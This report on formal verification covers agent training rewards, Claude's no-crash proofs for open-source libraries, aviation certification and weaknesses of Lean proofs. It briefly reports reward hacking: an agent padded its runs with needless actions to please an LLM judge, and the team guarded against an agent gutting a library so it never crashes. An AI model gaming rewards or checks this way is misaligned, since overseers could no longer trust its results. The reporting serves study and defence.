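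### Lean4AgenticRL: conditions as training rewards

In October 2026 a follow-up from Amazon Web Services and the University of Illinois used these conditions to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that earn high rewards more likely. Agents usually get a single reward at the end, which doesn't show which steps helped. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, add a reward for each stage of the work, such as reproducing the bug, according to whether its postconditions hold:

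| | Stage's conditions hold | Stage's conditions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A stage in a failed attempt therefore never earns more than a stage in a successful one. The stage rewards apply only to tasks that the agent never solves or solves at least 75% of the time, where the final result is less informative. A third reward is purely a penalty. The reward for a pointless action, such as running the same command for the third time in a row, drops to −1 or lower.

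The resulting models, LAR-9B and LAR-27B, beat their base models on all three benchmarks. TMax-9B was the strongest of the other models compared with LAR-9B.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3.5-9B (start) | TMax-9B | LAR-9B | Qwen-3.8-27B (start) | LAR-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 44.0% | 53.5% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3% | 27.2% | 32.8% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 69.6% | 77.3% |

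Further training often helps, so the team also compared the method with training on final results alone. In a short run on software tasks, training on final results alone improved performance for 15 steps, but performance was back near its starting level by step 20. With the new method, it improved for all 30 steps. These results support rewarding intermediate stages, but they don't show that Lean was necessary, because the team didn't test the same rewards computed by ordinary code without Lean.

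When the agent was trained on a language model's judgement without the penalty, it learned to satisfy the judge with needless actions, such as printing messages and rereading the same files. It repeated commands 67% more often than the untrained model did, and its score on SWE-Bench Verified was 49.4% instead of 56.0%. With the penalty, such behaviour almost disappeared. But the penalty covers only six known patterns, so an agent might learn others.

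Wang and colleagues state that three steps lie outside the formal guarantee: writing the formal workflow, dividing a run into stages and judging the conditions that need a language model. They had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 runs, and it found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the verdicts on whether a stage succeeded. Each run had about five stages, so if errors were independent, all five verdicts would be right in about 78% of runs (0.952⁵). That may be good enough for training, which averages over many runs, but it would be a poor basis for a proof about a single run.

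### A typed calculus for composing agents

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) avoids judgements about meaning. It defines a small formal language for combining agents, in which a call to a language model is simply a function from text to text. Rocq has checked the 42 theorems that make up the language's core theory. One is that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or stops at an explicit check. Another is that an agent limited to *n* rounds finishes within *n* rounds, provided that each call to a model or tool finishes.

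The theory covers only deterministic language models, which always give the same answer to the same input. Liu leaves random answers to future work. The translation from real configuration files into λ_A has also not been proved correct, because those files have no formal definition to compare it with. A tool based on the theory classified 94% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub as structurally incomplete. However, only 54% of its warnings were right when it read the configuration files alone, because many agents define part of their behaviour in Python. When it also read the Python code, at least 96% were right.

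λ_A uses simple types, without values in them. Liu argues that these suffice because agents mostly pass text around, and regards dependent types as a natural extension for checking structured output.

### Do these checks need dependent types?

The two Lean papers argue for using Lean because it can both handle data and do proofs by induction. Linear temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to true-or-false statements, can't describe the data inside a tool call or compare values at different moments. SMT solvers can handle data, but they generally can't do proofs by induction, which may be needed to verify a loop that can run any number of times.

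The first argument is right about basic temporal logic but not about TLA+, whose states can contain numbers, sets and records. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the formula `[](x' >= x)`, which means that a number never decreases from one state to the next. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives the rule that every edit must be matched by a later test run as an example of something beyond temporal logic. If one test run may cover several edits, basic temporal logic can express the rule as `[](edit => <>test)`. If each edit needs its own test run, basic temporal logic can't count them, but a TLA+ description can include a counter.

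Lean has a clearer advantage with properties that compare runs. Wayne explains that a TLA+ property has to hold of each run separately. Suppose an agent must not let a customer's private data influence what it sends to anyone else. This means that if two runs differ only in the private data, the agent must send everyone else the same messages in both. Lean can express this directly, while TLA+ needs a workaround, such as describing two copies of the system side by side.

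The main theorem in Lean4Agent's worked example is that a checking function returns `true` for one particular workflow. The proof uses `native_decide`, which compiles the function and runs it, and so adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The function goes through a finite list of steps and checks whether earlier steps supplied the facts each step requires. A Python program could do the same. A language like Lean would be needed to prove by induction that the function never approves a workflow with a missing fact, but the example doesn't use Lean this way.

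An SMT solver can also help with the problem Cherny's project left open, which is that a separate description can drift away from the code. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, avoids this by using a solver to check proofs about the program itself. Mészáros and colleagues, whose company Reasonable works on AI for verification, report that their agents turned more than 16,000 pairs of TLA+ descriptions and properties into over 3,000 machine-checked Verus proofs. Verus accepts only Rust, so agent software in TypeScript or Python would need a different tool.

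## Proof against fuzzing: 123 open-source libraries

Agent software relies on open-source libraries for jobs such as unpacking compressed files or reading JSON, the text format in which language models usually write tool calls. Many of these libraries are written in C or C++, where a program that reads or writes past the end of an array can crash or let an attacker take control. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes such libraries continuously.

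In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, turned some of these fuzz tests into theorems, and Claude proved them in Rocq. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the proofs cover compiled code from 123 libraries. Each proof covers one of 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

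### From a fuzz test to a theorem

To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a harness, a short function that passes one input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the example of a library that reads a stream of bytes piece by piece. With the names changed, its harness looks like this:

```c
int fuzz_one(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t out[64];
  stream *s = stream_open(data, size);   // treat the input as a stream
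  if (s) {
    stream_read(s, out, 64);             // read up to 64 bytes, once
    stream_close(s);
  }
  return 0;                              // reached only without a crash
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function over and over with different data. A clean run establishes that the program did not crash on the inputs tried. The project's software mechanically turns the same harness into a statement about every input under 64 MB. In simplified form:

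```coq
Theorem never_crashes :
  forall (input : list byte) (env : Environment),
    length input < limit ->                  (* any input under 64 MB *)
    exits_normally (run program input env).
```

As in Idris, this statement is a type, and a proof is a value of that type. The type mentions the value `program`, the compiled machine code. `env` stands for any memory layout and any response Linux might give, such as a refusal to provide more memory. `exits_normally` excludes crashes, failed assertions and endless loops.

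A fuzzer can't establish this by trying every input, because the 2⁶⁴ inputs of exactly eight bytes would alone take more than 580,000 years at a million a second. A proof instead sorts the inputs into cases. In the example, the stream starts at position zero. If the input has fewer than 64 bytes, `stream_read` copies all of it, and otherwise it copies the first 64 bytes. These two cases cover every length, and in both `stream_read` stays inside the input.

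Real libraries have far more cases, and their proofs are very long. Claude wrote about 180 million lines in total, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. People need to read very little of this because Rocq's kernel checks every step, but a soundness bug in the kernel could undermine the result.

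### Why the proof is about machine code

The project compiled each library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a relatively simple instruction set. Claude's proofs are about the compiled program rather than the C source code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. If the compiler had introduced a crash, the theorem about its output would be false, and Claude could not have proved it.

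The security firm Zellic takes the same approach for the x86 chips found in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, writes that one model of the chip can then be used for programs in many languages, including hand-written machine code. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

In machine code, a program that reads one byte too many often continues with the wrong data instead of crashing. The team therefore compiled C and C++ code with sanitizers, which insert checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or performs an operation that C leaves undefined. The theorem that the program never crashes then also rules out every memory error that these checks detect.

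But the proof holds only for that build. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm chips, and released versions are normally built without the sanitizers. Those versions are compiled separately, so a compiler bug like the one that affected Claude's word selection in 2025 could still break them.

The proof also relies on Theorem's model of RISC-V and Linux, which describes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget and all its code in one file. The model does not cover bugs that need two threads, such as the race conditions in the Claude Agent SDK, or faults in real hardware.

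### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Some of the theorems were false because the library had a bug. Claude then patched the library, the software generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved it. An agent could cheat by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To discourage this, the team penalised patches, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch. The guarantee for a patched library doesn't apply to the version people had been using.

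The project found hundreds of bugs, although OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try because it can run far more short inputs in the same time.

Simple arithmetic shows how a bug can need such a long input. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total as a signed 32-bit number, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. An input of 33,554,431 bytes works, but one more byte brings the total to 2,147,483,648, which does not fit, and the program may reserve far too little memory. A fuzzer that stays below 33 million bytes can run for years without finding this bug. In a proof, the length is a variable, so the attempt to show that the total always fits fails immediately.

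The theorem's size limit can hide a bug in the same way. If the program reserves only 16 bytes for each byte of input, the total first overflows when the input reaches 134,217,728 bytes. This is above the theorem's 64 MB limit, so the theorem would be true and the bug would remain. The team can raise the limit, but then has to regenerate the theorem and redo the proof.

Unlike the 3/*n* bound, the theorem holds below the limit even for inputs that an attacker picks, provided they reach the library in the way the harness describes.

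### One read or two

That last condition is the main weakness of the method, according to Lim and colleagues, fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore. Their stream library contains a bug that the harness above can't reveal:

```c
int stream_read(stream *s, uint8_t *out, size_t len) {
  if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;     // nothing left
  if (len > s->size) len = s->size;    // bug: should use size - pos
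  memcpy(out, s->data + s->pos, len);
  s->pos += len;
  return (int)len;
}
```

Suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes and makes two reads of 40 bytes each. After the first read, 24 bytes remain. The second read should stop after those 24, but the code compares the requested 40 with the total size of 64, so it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem about the harness is still true because the harness reads only once.

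Of the 123 libraries, 32 have published proofs. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of these and found that, on average, the fuzz harnesses called 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. They then used language models to write broader "verification harnesses". These treat the input as a list of instructions (such as open, read, read, close) and skip any call the library's documentation forbids.

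| Library | Purpose | Functions in fuzz harness | Functions in verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | reads and writes JSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| simdjson | reads JSON quickly | 13.1% | 90.3% |
| zstd | compresses data | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| zlib | compresses data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| cgif | writes GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat because they count only the functions that a harness calls by name. One call to cJSON's parser counts as one function even though it runs a large part of the library. The parser also handles untrusted text, so a proof about it covers more than 6.5% of the danger. Even a harness that calls 100% of the functions may not call them in every permitted order.

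Verification harnesses are harder to prove because the number of calls has no fixed limit. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted call. One invariant for the stream library is that the position never exceeds the size. The bug breaks this invariant because the second read moves the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes. Lim and colleagues published their harnesses as a challenge for others and have not proved them. They also used the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs.

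### Programs that run but give wrong answers

A JSON library that reads every number as zero would satisfy a no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. They break implicit rules about how the software should work, which a no-crash theorem doesn't include.

Some harnesses test more. One might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original. The theorem then guarantees that this round trip works for every input under 64 MB. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, because the harness doesn't check that the compressed output is smaller or that other programs can read it.

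To exclude those failures, the theorem has to specify the correct output. According to OpenNET, Claude did this for one piece of software, proving that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Few libraries implement a standard that precise.

### A Python interpreter with a proof

In another part of the project, also concerned with correct output, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. The proof used Verus, which relies on an SMT solver, so the trusted base includes the solver instead of Rocq's kernel.

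Python has no official formal description, so the one in the proof could have been wrong. As with Cedar, the team used random testing to check what the proof did not cover. They compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard version of Python, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

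### Fuzzing a program that has a proof

Fuzzing is still useful after a proof, as *Keel* (2026) illustrates. The Linux kernel can load small programs (BPF programs), and a programmer can attach a certificate to show that a program is safe. Keel checks these certificates for the kernel. Its developers proved that it accepts only valid reasoning, then ran it on about 64 million altered certificates alongside an older checker that had no such proof.

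Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. This is evidence that the compiled C code behaves as the proof's model of C predicts, which the theorem assumes. It doesn't strengthen the theorem itself, which already covers every certificate. Anthropic's proofs don't need that assumption because they are about the compiled program, but they do rely on a model of the chip and of Linux, which tests on real machines could check in the same way.

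The comparison also exposed bugs in the older checker, including two that the developers found only by fuzzing. Whenever the older checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, the developers read the case to decide whether the older checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, proofs on this scale took more work than almost anyone could put in. The standard comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

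The 239 theorems took Anthropic and Theorem a few weeks, far less than the seL4 proof took, but they are also much weaker. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than proving that it never crashes. Some of the effort has also moved from people to computers. Lim and colleagues list token cost, the price of the text that the language model reads and writes, among the things the method still has to reduce. On the other hand, all 239 proofs share one model of RISC-V and Linux, so each further library needs less new work from people.

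Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps, but only with an expert acting as its project manager. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs far cheaper and bring them into ordinary software development. He argued that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

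Anthropic's project supports this argument, since nobody could have reviewed 180 million lines by hand. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but isn't reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anthropic's project.

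These replies accept Kleppmann's point about how much work it takes to prove a given statement, but object that a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the statement is too narrow, like the theorem about a single read. Anthropic and Theorem got 239 statements with almost no extra work by reusing fuzz harnesses, but each statement covers only what its harness does.

Google DeepMind has shown that AI can also prove much deeper properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the unmodified Arm machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a user's keys can't read earlier messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs without human help. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications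 and the model of the chip. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

Signal was a favourable case because cryptographers had long ago defined properties like forward secrecy exactly. For most libraries, someone has to work out the rules from the documentation and the code. Language models can draft them, as they did for Lim and colleagues, but the researchers still reviewed every harness by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries for encrypted connections, because each has more than 2,000 public functions and its harness would be too large to review properly.

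## Proof and procedure in aircraft software certification

Civil aviation has detailed rules for reviewing specifications. A company that wants to put new software on an aircraft has to show a regulator where the software's requirements came from and give evidence that the program meets them. The main rules are in DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe issued in late 2011. A supplement, DO-333, sets out when a company may use formal methods, including proof, in place of tests.

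### Levels, reviews and coverage

The evidence a company needs depends on how bad a failure could be. Engineers work out the worst effect that a failure of the software could have on the aircraft, and this determines its level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
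| B | Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | High-level requirements only |
| E | None | Nothing |

According to Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues in *Formalise to automate*, Airbus software for fly-by-wire control, warnings and communication is usually level A, B or C, and maintenance software is usually level D or E.

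Engineers start with requirements for the aircraft system and derive high-level requirements for the software, such as "the program never enters error state E1". From these they derive low-level requirements for each function, then write the source code and compile it. Reviewers check the result of each step against the previous one, and records link each requirement to the code that implements it. Testers then run the compiled program with normal and abnormal inputs to check it against both sets of software requirements.

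Coverage measures how thorough these tests are. If the tests for all the requirements never execute a line of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if `on_ground && lever_back`. One test with both conditions true executes the code inside the `if`. Level B also requires a test in which the decision is false. Level A requires showing that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes at least three tests (both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false).

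*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) cites an estimate that verification can cost seven times as much as the rest of development. At Airbus, verification accounted for about 70% of development costs.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Under DO-333, a company can prove that the software meets a requirement instead of testing it. Line coverage makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the program, so the supplement replaces it with four other activities:

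- Engineers confirm that every requirement has a proof. They also identify and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.
- They show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on.
- They look for code that matches no requirement. DO-333 specifies a review or another analysis that is not formal.

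A solver can do part of the second activity. If one requirement covers altitudes above 10,000 feet and another covers altitudes below, the solver can detect that neither covers exactly 10,000. But it can't detect that a requirement about ice on the sensor is missing if nobody thought about ice. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

The company also has to justify its tools. DO-178C does not allow unsound tools, which can miss violations of the property they check. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus qualified its prover, Caveat, under the previous version of the standard by showing that it gave the expected results on representative cases. Confidence in the proofs therefore depended partly on tests of the prover. Lean and Rocq would have an advantage because they have small kernels,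 and independent programs can recheck their proofs.

Most such proofs are about source code, so the company has to show that the compiled program keeps the proved properties. It can examine the compiler's output or use a compiler that has itself been proved correct.

### Unit proof at Airbus and Dassault

Since 2002, Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests, which run one function on chosen inputs. It calls this method "unit proof" and has used it for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Airbus began before DO-333 existed, so it had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof in place of those tests.

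An engineer first writes each low-level requirement in logic, as a precondition on the function's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Another step produces the function in C. Caveat then works backwards from the postcondition to find the condition that must be true before the code runs. For example, for the statement `x = x + 3` and the postcondition `x <= 10`, the condition is `x <= 7`. The last step is to prove that the precondition guarantees this condition, which sometimes takes an engineer's help.

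Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiled code, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They give no figures for Airbus. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, and Ledinot worked for the aircraft maker Dassault, so this is not an independent comparison.

In an experiment, Dassault's engineers used Frama-C on flight control software for Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines, to show that a few hundred assertions held even with abnormal inputs. Most of the assertions were that a value stays within a range. Frama-C proved about 85% of them by calculating ranges wide enough to contain every possible value, and automatic provers handled the rest. The setup took a specialist about a month. The manual analysis that Frama-C replaced had taken about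 a month for every release, so Dassault saved roughly a month of work on each release after the first.

Airbus later developed a process in which engineers choose for each function whether to prove or test it. A configuration file records the choice, to ensure that every function is either proved or tested. Frama-C and SMT solvers prove the simpler C functions automatically, except that an engineer has to supply the loop invariants. Reviewers no longer compare a proved function's code with its low-level requirements. The target was to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. But Brahmi and colleagues considered completely formal development impractical for most avionics software.

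None of these provers is dependently typed. Caveat and Frama-C work on ordinary C, and engineers write the requirements separately in first-order logic instead of in the program's types. Dependent types may contribute through the compiler. Airbus's newer process uses a formally verified C compiler, and Souyris and colleagues had earlier considered CompCert, whose developers proved it correct in Rocq, a dependently typed prover. The aviation results are good evidence that proof can replace some tests in certified software, but not that Idris or Lean would be practical for writing it.

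### What each kind of evidence catches

A short function shows where tests, proof and review differ. It is an illustration, not code from an aircraft:

```c
/*@ requires 0 <= t0 < t1;              // second reading is later
    requires -2000 <= alt0 <= 60000;    // altitudes in feet
    requires -2000 <= alt1 <= 60000;
    ensures \result == (alt1 - alt0) / (t1 - t0); */
int climb_rate(int alt0, int t0, int alt1, int t1) {
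  return (alt1 - alt0) / (t1 - t0);     // feet per second
}
```

Suppose an engineer first writes the function without the conditions above it. A tester tries 1,000 feet at 0 seconds and 1,100 feet at 10 seconds, and gets the correct answer, 10. The function has no branches, so this one test reaches 100% coverage, even by the measure for level A. But if two readings have the same time, the program divides by zero. A careful tester would try equal times as an abnormal input, but coverage would be 100% even without that test.

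A proof that the function never divides by zero fails until the engineer adds the assumption `t0 < t1`. Someone must then justify this assumption, either by proving that every caller satisfies it or by providing evidence about the clock.

Suppose the altitude sensor freezes and keeps sending 5,000 feet with new timestamps. The function returns zero, as specified, even though the aircraft may be descending. The proof and the completeness check both succeed because the specification gives an output for every permitted input. A reviewer who knows how altitude sensors fail could point out that a requirement is missing.

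Most of the remaining danger seems to lie in the requirements. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since the standard appeared in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements, and that errors in fielded systems tended to be in the requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, fit this pattern. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its designers had specified, so a proof that it met that specification would have succeeded. Reviews can find a missing requirement but are not certain to, and in this case they also failed to correct the specification.

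Other faults in `climb_rate` would call for other evidence:

| Fault | Evidence most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Two readings have the same time | Proof |
| Nobody specified what to do if the sensor freezes | Review |
| Another function passes metres instead of feet | Test of the functions together |
| The processor divides incorrectly | Test on the aircraft's hardware |
| The aircraft carries an older version than the proved one | Records of which version was installed |

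Unit proof would miss a misunderstanding over metres because it covers each function separately. Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs about groups of functions to catch such misunderstandings. They expected tests on real hardware to remain necessary, partly because a new aircraft often has new computers, and software tests help find defects in those computers.

Aviation came to rely heavily on procedure because reviews and tests could not prove the absence of errors. Following the procedure gives reasonable confidence in the whole product, including parts that nobody can specify exactly and no proof can cover. DO-333 combines proof and procedure by letting a proof replace tests while people remain responsible for the requirements and assumptions.

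### Why the rules fit learned components badly

In a conventional program, an auditor can use the records to trace a requirement such as "warn the crew below 500 feet" to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, and read it. An auditor can't do this for a neural network that has to recognise runways in camera images. Training adjusts all the network's weights together, and each weight can affect the answer for many images, so no part of the requirement traces to a particular weight. The auditor can easily trace the code that runs the network, but that code is the same whether the weights are good or bad.

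Test coverage of neural networks has the same problem. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Proof doesn't solve this, because nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a runway.

Engineers can specify the conversion of a trained network more exactly. They usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's much smaller one, which can slightly change its outputs. A specification could require the two versions' outputs to differ by no more than a fixed amount for every image. A proof would show that the aircraft runs the network the engineers trained, within that limit, but not that the network recognises runways.

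### What the regulators ask for instead

EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee had aimed for June, and the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

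The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment, and only up to level C. It adds a stage between the system's requirements and its software. In that stage, engineers specify what the learned component should do, check that the data are complete, correct and representative, and test the trained model on separate data. They also have to show that the model performs as well after conversion as before. The software that runs the model still has to follow DO-178C.

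The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance" and asks for evidence that a model works throughout its declared operating conditions, including on inputs outside its training data, and that small disturbances don't disrupt it. EASA (2026) also asks how people will oversee the system and how operators will notice if its performance declines. Much of this evidence is statistical. If a network made no errors on 100,000 independent test images, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on its error rate, but the bound would apply only to flights that produce similar images.

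EASA's rules are not final either. In November 2025 the agency proposed general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still awaiting responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with little or no human involvement, with comments due by 12 August.

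The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify, at level D, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The case was favourable because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the engineers answers to compare it with. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

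### Quality management in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also relies on procedure. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and records, and a statement of who is responsible for what. Unlike DO-178C, the article sets no measure of test coverage. Providers may use proofs to verify a design but don't have to. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Aviation is an exception and keeps its own system of certification and enforcement. New aviation rules must take into account the technical requirements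 in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, but Article 17 is in Section 3.

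## When a passing check misleads: Lean, Rocq, Idris and lean-zip

A regulator who accepts a proof in place of tests, as DO-333 allows, relies on a program to check the proof. Several incidents in 2026 showed that a proof assistant can accept a file when something important is wrong. The theorem may not mean what its name suggests, the proof may use an unjustified assumption, or the checker may have a bug. Even a program with a valid proof can crash in code that the proof doesn't cover.

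### Theorems that state the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code below is a slightly rearranged copy of a faulty Lean version that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
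```

Lean accepts this definition. But its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A mistake like this usually comes to light, because nobody can prove the false statement. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, since its proof succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick uses the fact that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0. In simplified form:

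```lean
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q, Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every `n` from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the original version. Karazoupis then checked the pair against 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

Software specifications can contain the same trap. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that an agent never spends more than its budget:

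```lean
theorem never_overspends (budget spent : Nat) :
    budget - spent ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

This holds even if the agent has spent ten times its budget. The programmer should have written `spent ≤ budget`, which Lean would not accept without a proof about the program that does the spending.

Sometimes the statement is correct but isn't the one readers have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, by Buzzard's count. In around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees the Lean code could easily assume that it covers the conjecture.

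The obvious remedy is to read the statement, which takes a Lean user a few seconds for Fermat's theorem but can take weeks for other theorems. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the important definitions, and he considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense for errors like the one with zero, since a garbled definition would probably make the theorem false, but it gives no protection against errors like the one in `never_overspends`. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's library poses a similar problem, because it contains 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

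Even a valid formal proof of a correct statement doesn't confirm the argument written in English. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean code. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, because it sums a different series. The Lean proof establishes the main result, but a mathematician who reuses the printed lemma has no machine check of it.

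A smaller experiment by Bastounis and colleagues shows how this happens. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The wrong proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Similarly, if a design document gives a wrong explanation of why a protocol is safe, an agent could prove the protocol safe with a different argument and leave the wrong explanation in place for the next engineer.

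### Assumptions in place of proofs

Lean lets a programmer postpone a proof by writing `sorry`, and it lets anyone declare a new axiom. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, this includes false ones:

```lean
axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem oops : 2 + 2 = 5 := bad

#print axioms oops      -- lists `bad`
```

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows two blue check marks for a theorem with an accepted proof, even if that proof uses an earlier lemma that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this by listing everything the theorem and its lemmas assume. Three standard axioms are harmless, but anything else on the list needs an explanation.

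In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny ran seven tiny files through the usual checks. Lean built all seven. The last column shows the result from nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, which Sonny set to allow only the standard axioms.

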